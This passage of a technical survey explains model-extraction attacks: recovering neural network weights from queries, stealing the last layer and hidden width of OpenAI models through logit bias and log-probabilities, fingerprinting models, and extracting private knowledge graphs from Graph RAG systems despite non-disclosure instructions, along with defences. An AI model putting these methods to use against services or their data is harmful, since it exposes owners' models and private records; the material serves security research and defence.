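| right | left | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| left | right | −2 | 0 | 3 |
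| left | left | −5 | −3 | 0 |

Only the first row matches the measured slopes. But n neurons have 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of directions, so trying them all quickly becomes impossible as layers get wider.

### What the answers leave open

A network's outputs can't show the order of its neurons or how each neuron's strength is split between its incoming and outgoing weights. For example, 2·ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(2x − 2) and 0.5·ReLU(4x − 4) are equal for every x.

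Even the number of neurons can be uncertain. Two neurons of strength 1 that both switch on at x = 1 have the same combined effect as one neuron of strength 2 that switches on at the same point, and a neuron that never switches on has no effect.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a hard label stays the same if the last layer multiplies all the logits by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each, even an amount that varies with the input. An attacker who receives only hard labels can therefore hope to rebuild the classifier but not its original scores.

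### Peeling off one layer at a time

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned the search for bends into an attack on networks with several layers and many inputs. They treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher. The attack works as follows:

1. **Find bends.** The attacker picks random lines through the space of inputs and searches along each one, as in the example.
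2. **Get the neuron's weight direction.** Suppose the neuron is 2·ReLU(3x − 4y + 1) and the attacker has found its bend at x = 1, y = 1. Crossing the bend changes the output's slope along x by 6 and along y by −8. The ratio, 3 to −4, gives the direction of the incoming weights whatever the outgoing weight is. The neuron's input is zero at the bend, so 3 − 4 + bias = 0 and the bias is 1 on the same scale.
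3. **Pick out the first layer.** Different points on a first-layer neuron's bend give the same weight direction. Points on a deeper neuron's bend usually give different ones, because first-layer neurons switch on and off between them. The attacker keeps the directions that recur.
4. **Settle the signs.** The attacker looks for inputs that change only one neuron's value. If pushing the value one way from the bend leaves the output unchanged, that is the inactive side. This requires layers that don't get wider from one to the next. Otherwise the attacker tries combinations of signs.
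5. **Peel off the layer and repeat.** The attacker can now calculate the first layer's outputs and treat them as the inputs to a smaller network.

Later layers are harder to recover. On average, about half of a layer's neurons are off for any given input, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker must combine partial results from several bends of the same neuron. Carlini and colleagues also found that errors grow between layers. An error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, which can ruin the recovery of the third, so they added a step that refines each layer before moving to the next.

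Their largest target had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 weights, not counting biases. Recovering it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸. A network with three hidden layers took 228,000 queries, but it had only 1,110 weights.

### Reaching the eighth layer

For several years, depth was the main obstacle. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues published a much faster way to determine neurons' signs. It nudges the input in the direction that changes one neuron's value the most, and the output tends to change more on the side where the neuron is active. They tested it on eight layers of 256 neurons but assumed that the attacker already knew every weight direction. Foerster and colleagues then found that attacks couldn't recover the directions beyond the third layer, and that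 the signs of some neurons stayed uncertain no matter how many bends they tested.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, identified two reasons for the failure in deeper layers. The equations for a neuron's weights often had more than one solution, and the attack returned a wrong one. Bends from later layers could also look like bends from the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues collected more bends to narrow the equations to one solution, and filtered out the misleading ones. They determined signs by measuring how the output's slope depends on each neuron, much as in the table of slopes above, and used the nudging method only for the neurons where it was most reliable.

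The table shows their results for three networks, each with eight hidden layers. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The recovery figures leave out weights that can never affect the output. The last column gives the share of inputs for which no missing weight matters.

| Network | Queries | Time | Weights recovered | Unaffected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
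| MNIST, 8 neurons per layer | 209 million | 2 h 6 min | 99.71% | 74% |
| MNIST, 16 neurons per layer | 374 million | 11 h 17 min | 99.82% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 neurons per layer | 884 million | 27 h 38 min | 99.91% | 92% |

The percentage of weights recovered makes the attack look more complete than it is. In the smallest network, 93% of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to attack. The attack missed only 19 weights that matter, but they affect 26% of inputs. In these tests, the attacker also received the correct earlier layers before attacking each new one. Complete attacks without that help, on the two networks with eight neurons per layer, produced copies with a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

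More queries would not recover all the missing weights. If a neuron is off at every bend the attacker can find for a neuron in the next layer, the weight between the two has no effect at those bends, though it may matter for inputs where both neurons are on. Eight of the 19 missing weights were of this kind. Doubling the number of bends recovered six of the other 11 but none of these eight.

The attack also wastes computation by calculating weight directions for huge numbers of bends before sorting them. In *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, Duan and Tang (2026) propose screening the bends before that calculation.

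### When the service returns only a label

A hard label doesn't change gradually, so it has no slope to measure. The attacker instead studies the decision boundary, where the label changes. Suppose a service returns "cat" for an input (x, y) if y is greater than 2·ReLU(x − 1) and "dog" otherwise. The boundary follows y = 0 until x = 1, then rises with a slope of 2. The bend shows where the neuron switches on.

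To find a point on the boundary, the attacker starts with one input labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", queries the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the interval in which the label changes. Forty halvings narrow it to about a trillionth of its original length. The attacker then moves along the boundary until it bends.

With two inputs, a bend is a single point, and many lines pass through a point, so the attacker needs two bends from the same neuron to find the line where that neuron switches. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface with creases, like folded paper. Each crease lies in the plane where one neuron switches, so two creases from the same neuron determine the plane and therefore the direction of the neuron's weights. The attacker can then peel off the layer as before.

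Each measurement takes many queries when the attacker sees only labels. The attacker has to find the tilt of the boundary on both sides of every crease, which takes one search per input value on each side. For a 784-pixel image and 40 halvings per search, a single crease takes about 63,000 queries.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) reports that the attack worked only on limited models and took exponential time. Carlini and colleagues (2025) followed with a method whose running time, they argued, grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and layers. It is still slow in practice because it must work out which creases belong to the same neuron. The time this takes grows with the square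 of the number of creases and the cube of the layer's width. For 10,000 creases and a layer of 256 neurons, it takes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reformulates the attack algebraically to reduce this work.

Ito and colleagues question whether the number of queries is polynomial. A neuron that is on for almost every input leaves hardly any bends to find. In networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons, they found that the rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. If a neuron is on with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p), and the share of bends the attack found for each neuron was roughly proportional to this probability. A neuron that is off for one input in a million is therefore about 250,000 times harder to find than one that is on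 half the time.

An attacker can safely ignore a neuron that is always off, but ignoring one that is always on causes errors in the next layer. Suppose a neuron in that layer computes ReLU(a + b − 3), where b comes from an always-on neuron that the attacker has missed. The attacker's equations can't account for changes in b, so they produce wrong weights for a as well. Ito and colleagues propose cross-layer extraction, which uses the next layer's bends to work out what the missing neuron contributes. The resulting copy gives the same outputs as the original network as long as the neuron stays on, even if the two networks' weights differ.

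Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues see always-on neurons as less of a problem. They argue that such a neuron acts as a fixed linear function, which the attacker absorbs when recovering the last layer. This argument works for neurons just before the last layer, but it is harder to reconcile with the error that Ito and colleagues derive for intermediate layers. In their own experiments, they let each input value range from −1,000 to 1,000, partly to keep such neurons rare.

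Biswas and colleagues intend their attack for services that return only labels, but, as they disclose, their current program also reads the target's gradients, hidden values and some of its true weights. Even with this help, their copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. On the two smallest artificial networks, agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9%. It stayed high when they stopped using the true weights to settle signs, even though more of the signs were then wrong, so high agreement does not show that an attacker has found the original weights.

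### Recovering a convolutional architecture

Most of these attacks assume the attacker already knows how many layers the network has and how wide they are. In a fully connected network, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, the attacker can find a layer's width by counting its neurons. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, regard this problem as settled, citing work from 2020 onwards, most recently by Shen and colleagues in September 2026. The count can still be too low, because it may miss neurons that never switch. In the larger MNIST network in the table above, the eighth layer had 16 neurons, but only 12 switched anywhere in the range searched.

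Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have a more complicated design. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. The stride is how far the kernel moves each time. Padding adds zeros around the image so that the kernel can overlap the edge. Each output channel has its own kernel. A pooling step may then shrink the result by keeping the largest value (max pooling) or the average (average pooling) of each small window.

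Liu, Ma and colleagues observed that the weight directions that existing attacks recover reveal these choices. The table illustrates this with an invented one-dimensional image of eight pixels and a kernel of (2, 5, 3). Each vector has one entry per pixel, except in the last row. The attacker knows each vector only up to a scalar multiple.

| Source of the bend | Recovered vector | What the attacker learns |
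|---|---|---|
| Neuron in a fully connected layer | 4, −1, 2, 7, −3, 5, 1, −2 | No zeros, so nothing suggests a convolution |
| Neuron in a convolutional layer | 0, 0, 2, 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 | The kernel is three pixels wide |
| Its neighbour | 0, 0, 0, 4, 10, 6, 0, 0 | The ratios match, so the kernel is the same, and the stride is 1 |
| Neuron at the edge | 5, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The kernel's first weight fell outside the image, so the layer uses padding |
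| Neuron in another channel | 0, 1, −4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The ratios differ, so there is a second kernel |
| Two values tied for largest in max pooling | 0, 0, 2, 3, −2, −3, 0, 0 | One copy of the kernel minus another, one pixel along |
| Next layer's neuron, after average pooling | 0, 0, 4, 4, 6, 6, 0, 0 | Each weight appears twice, so the window covers two values |

With real images the pattern is two-dimensional, so a 5×5 kernel leaves a 5×5 patch of non-zero entries. The smallest distance between two patches gives the stride, and the number of distinct sets of ratios gives the number of channels.

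Max pooling creates extra bends because the output changes slope when a different value becomes the largest. The width of the pooling window is the largest shift between the two copies of the kernel, measured in strides, plus one. Average pooling creates no bends of its own, so the attacker must recognise it from the repeated values in the next layer.

Bends from deeper convolutional layers can interfere with the attack, because their patches consist of several of the current layer's patches joined together. The attack filters them out by checking which bends share the same shape and ratios. The same attack works with hard labels, because creases in the decision boundary lead to the same vectors as bends in the scores.

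The attack recovered the exact architecture of every tested network, both from raw scores and from hard labels. The standard test networks had two convolutional layers followed by one or two fully connected ones. For the network with one fully connected layer, recovering all the weights from raw scores took about 1.46 million queries and 159 seconds. Finding the architecture took about 214,000 of those queries and 17 of those seconds. This step adds few queries because it reuses measurements the attacker needs for the weights anyway. Oh and colleagues' predictor needed only 100 queries, but it identified the number of convolutional layers correctly at most 80% of the time.

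All these standard networks used 5×5 kernels, a stride of 1, no padding and 2×2 max pooling, and differed only in their number of channels. The main evidence that the method handles other designs comes from one network that Liu, Ma and colleagues built for the purpose:

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Padding | Channels | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 1 | Yes | 1 | None |
| 2 | 5×5 | 1 | Yes | 2 | Average, 2×2 |
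| 3 | 3×3 | 2 | No | 3 | Maximum, 3×3 |

The attack recovered every entry, using 700 bends per layer and raw scores, but this network has fewer than 800 weights, not counting biases. The attacker also has to recover each layer's weights before moving to the next, so the method works only as deep as the we

recovery does. It also assumes a simple chain, with all the convolutional layers before the fully connected ones, which rules out networks with shortcuts that skip layers, such as the widely used ResNet.

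### Other networks and shared assumptions

The 2020 attack covered only ReLU networks, and researchers have since extended it to several other kinds. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack to networks whose neurons shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. These neurons still put a bend in the network's output, but they have no inactive side where their own output stops changing, so the older methods of finding signs fail or become slow. The new attack recovers each neuron's sign together with the factor by which it shrinks negative inputs.

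The attack also works when the service returns only the probabilities of the top few classes. Softmax turns straight lines into curves, but the attacker can undo this because the log of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. In the first section's example of a posterior, ln(0.659/0.242) is 1.0, the difference between logits of 2.0 and 1.0. *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case where a PReLU network returns only labels.

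Other work from 2026 adapts the method to more kinds of network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues) covers several more activations. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues) applies the attack to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues) shows how to recover, from labels, the weights of convolutional networks with average pooling, but assumes the architecture is known.

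Methods that look for sharp bends don't work on sigmoid networks, because a sigmoid is a smooth curve. In 1994 Fefferman proved that a sigmoid network's outputs still determine its architecture and weights, apart from changes that leave every output the same. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to recover them.

The attacks also depend on very precise arithmetic. A bend with a slope jump of 2 gives a second difference of only 0.002 when the attacker moves the input by 0.001 each way. Rounding the scores to two decimal places would hide that difference. Larger steps make the signal stronger but risk crossing other neurons' bends. Rounding the scores doesn't stop an attack that uses only labels, but it still needs the model to calculate precisely enough for the boundary to have sharp creases. The studies assume 64-bit arithmetic or similar precision, but many deployed networks use 16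 bits or fewer.

Attackers must also be able to submit any numbers they like. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues used inputs from −1,000 to 1,000, far beyond ordinary pixel values, and an image service that accepts only 256 brightness levels per pixel wouldn't allow the tiny steps these searches need. Attackers who can measure a processor's timing or cache use can learn the architecture in other ways, but those methods require more than the model's outputs.

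These attacks have recovered the weights of networks that are tiny by current standards. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues attacked networks with eight hidden layers of only 8 or 16 neurons each. Attacks on deployed language models have targeted only the last layer. None of these studies attacked a GNN. A GCN with ReLU is piecewise linear in the nodes' features if the graph is fixed, so the same approach might work, but the attacker would have to separate the effect of the weights from that of the private edges.

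## Tests on deployed language models

The attacks that recover a network layer by layer don't work on commercial language models, which are far larger, accept only text and contain components those attacks can't handle. In 2024 two research teams studied only the last layer of OpenAI's models and found that they could work out a model's hidden width from the scores available to customers. The hidden width is the number of values the rest of the network passes to the last layer.

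### Why the scores reveal the width

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it turns the text so far into a hidden vector of h numbers, then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to get one logit for each token. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand.

Each logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of W's h columns, so all the logit vectors lie in a space of at most h dimensions, however large the vocabulary. If an attacker collects more than h of them, the later ones will be linear combinations of earlier ones.

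Here is an invented model with five words and a hidden width of two. The attacker sees only the last four columns.

| Word | Row of W | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| bird | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
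| cow | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The attacker doesn't see the hidden vectors in the first row either. Answer C is A plus B, and D is A minus B, so only two of the four answers are independent.

With thousands of answers nobody could spot this by eye, so the attacker computes singular values. These measure how much the answers vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the number that aren't zero is the number of independent answers. One way to get them is to take the dot product of every pair of answers:

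$$\begin{pmatrix}7&0&7&7\\0&3&3&-3\\7&3&10&4\\7&-3&4&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 21, 9, 0 and 0. The singular values are their square roots, 4.58, 3, 0 and 0. Two are non-zero, so the width is two. With only answers A and B, both singular values would have been non-zero, and the attacker couldn't have ruled out a larger width.

Rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models and got the width right to within one for five of them. The method measures the width a model uses, which can differ from the width it was designed with. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision the model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions.

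Most services return log-probabilities instead of logits. A log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token but differs between answers. That can add one dimension to the space the outputs span, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains, but subtracting each answer's average log-probability removes it.

### Rebuilding the missing scores

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for tasks such as blocking unwanted words. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to recover the other tokens' log-probabilities.

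Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 5 and another token has a logit of 1. Adding a bias of 100 to the second token raises its logit to 101 and brings it into the top five. The two log-probabilities now differ by 96, and subtracting this from the bias gives the original difference of 4. Each query can measure four tokens this way, with the most likely token in the fifth place as the reference. Measuring 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries. Finding the width h takes fewer because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens.

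The attack also works without log-probabilities, as long as the attacker can still add a bias to a token's logit. The attacker searches for the smallest bias that makes the model output a given token, which equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. The most efficient version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the method above.

### What the 2024 tests found

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024, with the company's permission.

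| Model | Hidden width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

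OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. It had already retired the other models. The researchers also recovered W for ada and babbage, with a typical error below 0.001 when compared with the real weights. They then deleted the data.

As with smaller networks, the attack can recover W only up to changes that leave every output the same. An invertible transformation of W has no effect on the outputs if the hidden vectors undergo the inverse transformation, so the comparison with the real weights allowed for such transformations.

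The paper is inconsistent about how far the tests went. According to its text, recovering the whole layer worked on all five models, but its results table marks this step as not done on the last three, to protect the weights. The paper also names GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but gives no results for either.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness. In February 2024, the researchers collected nearly 6,000 full answers from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only make the width look larger.

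The two teams agree on the method, but outsiders can't check whether their GPT-3.5 results agree, because one team withheld its figures and the teams tested different versions. The power-of-two argument is also weak, because the confirmed width of babbage-002 is 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

Tests on live services provide evidence that laboratory tests can't, because the researchers didn't know the models' designs in advance and had to pay to query them through a real interface. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service gave slightly different scores when they repeated a query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They had to use the gap between the scores of two tokens they left unbiased to work out which copy had answered, and this made each full set of scores several times more expensive to obtain. These tests covered one company's interface in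 early 2024, and that interface has since changed.

### Changing the interface or adding noise

OpenAI and Google both modified their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user on OpenAI's forum dated one change to 3 March. After that change, logit bias still affected which token the model chose, but it no longer altered the log-probabilities. This stops the cheap method, which used the bias to push a token into the top five so that its log-probability would be returned.

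In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) described OpenAI's interface as still open to the search for the smallest bias. They used the scores to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as a company's secret instructions to its chatbot.

Attackers can also use fewer queries once they know the space the answers lie in. In the toy model, the score for "fish" is always the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", so two scores determine all five. In a real model, about h scores determine the other tens of thousands.

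Finlayson and colleagues say that removing logit bias would block all these methods, but customers use it to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing queries that ask for both a bias and log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. An owner can also add random extra dimensions to the last layer. In a test by Carlini and colleagues, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

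Noise in the scores makes the recovered matrix less accurate, but it does less to hide the width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added increasing amounts to a toy model with a width of 64:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Width found | Size of the drop in singular values | Error in the recovered matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64 | 248-fold | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 25-fold | 0.003 |
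| 1 | 64 | 2.6-fold | 0.036 |

The logits were roughly of size 1, so the noise in the last row is large. A real model may be easier to protect, because it uses some directions much less than others and noise would hide those first. The service must also reuse the same noise when a customer repeats a query, as with noise that hides edges. Rounding the model's weights isn't enough to hide the width. Carlini and colleagues found the width of Llama-7B just as easily with 8-bit and 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights.

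Hiding scores does little to stop an attacker who wants to copy a model's abilities. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, trained a small model to solve maths problems and then tried to pass its skill to a copy of the untrained original. Training the copy on the top few scores transferred 12% of the improvement, training it on all the scores transferred 56%, and training it on the text of the trained model's worked solutions transferred 96%.

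### What services return now

The features behind the 2024 attacks are now much harder to find together. OpenAI's help page still offers logit bias, but only on "supported" models. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists log-probabilities and logit bias among the features unsupported by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can't run with its reasoning turned off. If the same restriction applies to Astra, neither version of the 2024 attack would work on it.

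In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread, a user reports that the GPT-5.4 series still returns the log-probability of each token it chooses, but gives an error when asked for those of the top tokens. Without logit bias, an attacker would have to wait for the model to choose a token by chance to learn its log-probability.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored log-probabilities on several live services that year, including xAI's grok-4. Finlayson and colleagues therefore probably overstated the case when they wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them.

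Where log-probabilities are available, they can reveal details other than width. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used them to infer how precisely a model stores its logits (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*). Suppose a model stores logits only in steps of 0.5, and the service returns log-probabilities of −0.241, −1.741 and −3.241. Adding 0.241 to each gives 0, −1.5 and −3, which are all multiples of 0.5. Twenty values are very unlikely to fit this pattern by chance. The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

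### Identifying a model from its scores

A model's space of possible outputs reveals its identity as well as its width, because two models with different last layers almost never have the same space. In the toy example, the model could have produced scores of 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, but not 1, 1, 3, 0 and 2, because the score for "fish" must equal the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog".

Finlayson and colleagues (2024) compared one output from a small open model, Pythia-70m, with the output spaces of versions saved at different points in training. The output fit only the space of the version that had produced it. A customer could use this test to check for unannounced updates. If the scores change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, propose a similar test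 for catching a company that passes off somebody else's model as its own.

This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has worked out the space can invent scores that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a stricter condition. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all hidden vectors on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipse, and the model's scores must lie on that ellipse. In the toy model, hidden vectors of length 1 would give an ellipse with half-widths of 2.65 and 1.73.

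Researchers tested four open models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, after adjusting each model's scores to lie in the others' spaces. The model that had produced an answer was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. A single answer was enough to identify the model if it included a score for every token.

To forge the ellipse, an attacker must first work it out, which takes about h²/2 answers instead of h, where h is the model's width. At September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The calculation is a bigger obstacle, because doubling the width multiplies the computing time by about 64. The researchers extrapolate that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights, but they call this a rough guide, and a better algorithm could change it.

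They suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes about whether the model produced a harmful answer. But the check applies to the scores for one token at a time, so a forger could still assemble a false text from genuine sets of scores.

None of these tests can be run on a service that returns only text, but the service can still be identified. *DistDNA* (2026) compares a service's replies with samples collected earlier from known services. Across 106 live services, it matched 208 of 212 sets of samples to the right service. Each set contained four replies to each of 20 prompts. The method works only if the service is already in the collection, and it gives no information about the model's width.

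### What the width leaves hidden

An attacker who knows a model's width still can't work out its size without knowing the number of layers. A standard transformer layer of width h has about 12h² weights, or 200 million for a width of 4,096. At that width, 32 layers have about 6.4 billion weights and 64 layers have 12.9 billion. The attacker can't tell from the scores how many layers the model has, how its attention is arranged, or what data it was trained on.

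Recovering W as well reveals only a small share of the model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, W has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total.

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover anything beyond the last layer. Khilar argues that part of the obstacle is an ambiguity also found in smaller networks: different inner layers can produce identical outputs. In one toy model, an attacker could never determine 87.5% of the weights in one inner matrix, because the inputs varied in only 8 of 64 directions. That percentage is specific to the toy's inputs and probably doesn't carry over to real models. Khilar leaves open whether anyone can prove a similar limit for them.

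## Experiments on knowledge graphs and teams of language-model agents

A language model's answers can also expose a private graph that isn't part of the model. Some services answer questions from a private database of linked facts. Others use a team of language models that pass messages along a private network before one of them replies. In both cases, an outsider tries to infer the graph from text instead of scores.

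### How a knowledge graph gets into the answers

A knowledge graph stores facts as typed links, or edges, between entities. For example, "Ana approves the payroll budget" becomes an edge of type "approves" from Ana to the payroll budget. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up records relevant to each question and adds them to the language model's prompt. Graph RAG finds the entities in a knowledge graph that best match the question, follows their edges to collect a small connected piece of the graph, and writes that piece into the prompt, often as a table. The model's answer therefore tends to mention those entities and relations.

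Suppose Ana is a node with twelve edges in a knowledge graph, and the system puts at most five of them into each prompt. A general question about Ana might retrieve her manager and her projects, while a question about contracts might retrieve her suppliers. By asking more questions and combining the answers, an outsider can gradually reconstruct Ana's neighbourhood. Link stealing from a GNN has to infer edges statistically, but here the edges appear in the text of the answers. The attack is harder when the model refuses to answer, rewords a relation so that its type is lost, or invents a relation.

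### Rebuilding one entity's neighbourhood

In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called GRASP on two knowledge graphs, one built from 5,000 emails from the energy company Enron and one from 5,000 medical conversations. They ran Microsoft's GraphRAG software, which retrieved ten relations per query, and instructed the model not to disclose the graph. The attacker knew the name of a target entity but none of its edges, and sent at most ten queries about it. In GRASP, the attacker asks for relations in a fixed format, gets the model to keep records separate, and changes the questions when they stop producing new relations.

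The table gives average percentages over 50 entities with at least five edges each. A relation counts as correct only if both entities, the direction and the type are right.

| Model | Emails: precision | Emails: recall | Medical: precision | Medical: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.9 | 66.4 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.8 | 67.9 | 72.5 | 56.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 78.9 |
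| Qwen3 30B | 70.8 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |

Earlier attacks mostly told the model to repeat its records, which made their purpose obvious. On the emails, the best of them had an F1 of 50% against Qwen3 but less than 1% against GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

When records were not kept apart, precision on the emails with GPT-4o-mini fell from 64.9% to 34.4%, mostly because the model mixed records up. For example, if the table shows that A called B and that C called D, the model might report that A called D.

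Average recall per entity understates how much is missing from large neighbourhoods. The 50 email entities had 634 relations, and GRASP found 54.1% of them with GPT-4o-mini, although its average recall per entity was 66.4%. The attacks together missed 191 relations. Most of these were minor relations of well-connected entities, and such relations are rarely among the ten that the system retrieves.

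Other limits mattered less. Cutting the queries per entity from ten to three lowered F1 only from 65.6% to 63.2%. On a graph built from more than 50,000 emails, F1 ranged from 52.7% to 70.0% across three models. An attacker who didn't know any names could first collect 700 real entities with 29 general queries, then reach an F1 of 54.9%. The attacker can also move on to an entity's neighbours, but errors build up, and F1 fell to 52.5% for relations two steps away and 33.8% for three.

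The attacks used only the systems' written answers, although the researchers had built those systems themselves. The Enron emails are public, so a model may have learned some of the facts in training. Asking the same questions without the knowledge graph would show how many of them it had learned, but it would be hard for a model to match a relation's exact type from memory.

### Working outwards through the whole graph

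*GraphSteal* (Gu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack meant to recover whole graphs. The attacker asks about one entity, then about each neighbour revealed in the answers, and so on. The researchers tried this on parts of MIMIC-IV, a set of anonymised hospital records, and Freebase, a public collection of general facts. The two target systems were LightRAG, which retrieves records by similarity, and Think-on-Graph, in which a language model explores the graph step by step.

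The attack is reported to recover "over 90%" of the original graph, but none of the three measures used gives the share of edges recovered. The first is the share of entities recovered, which ranged from 89% to 96%. An attacker who listed every entity and no edges would score 100% on it. The second is the size of the largest piece that the real and recovered graphs have in common, also counted in entities. The third is the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, which counts changes to entities and edges together.

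The attack also recovers a smaller share of entities as graphs grow. On MIMIC-IV it recovered 92.3% of entities in graphs of 100 to 500 nodes but 63.9% in those above 5,000. Large graphs contain entities with more neighbours than fit into one prompt or answer. The main results on MIMIC-IV average about 93%, higher than the score for the smallest graphs, so they can't be a fair average over all sizes.

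A separate version of the attack targets one patient's details. On MIMIC-IV, its precision was 88% to 93% and its recall was 87% to 91%. The hospital results are more convincing than the Freebase results, because language models have already learned many Freebase facts in training and could output them without the private graph.

### Protecting a knowledge graph

An instruction not to disclose the graph did little against either attack. Gu and colleagues also tried cutting the maximum answer length from 200 to 100 tokens. This reduced recovery on large graphs, but it helped less on small ones and gave ordinary users worse answers.

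Song and colleagues propose two changes to the table in the prompt. One gives every record the same identifier, which makes it harder for the model to tell records apart. The other adds decoy columns of wrong names, which the model is told to ignore when it answers ordinary questions. The results table shows how well GRASP did on the emails, in percent.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: precision | GPT-4o-mini: recall | Qwen3: precision | Qwen3: recall |
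|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Instruction not to disclose | 64.9 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 76.0 |
| The same, plus an instruction to reject extraction attempts | 61.9 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| Same identifier on every record | 43.4 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 65.7 |
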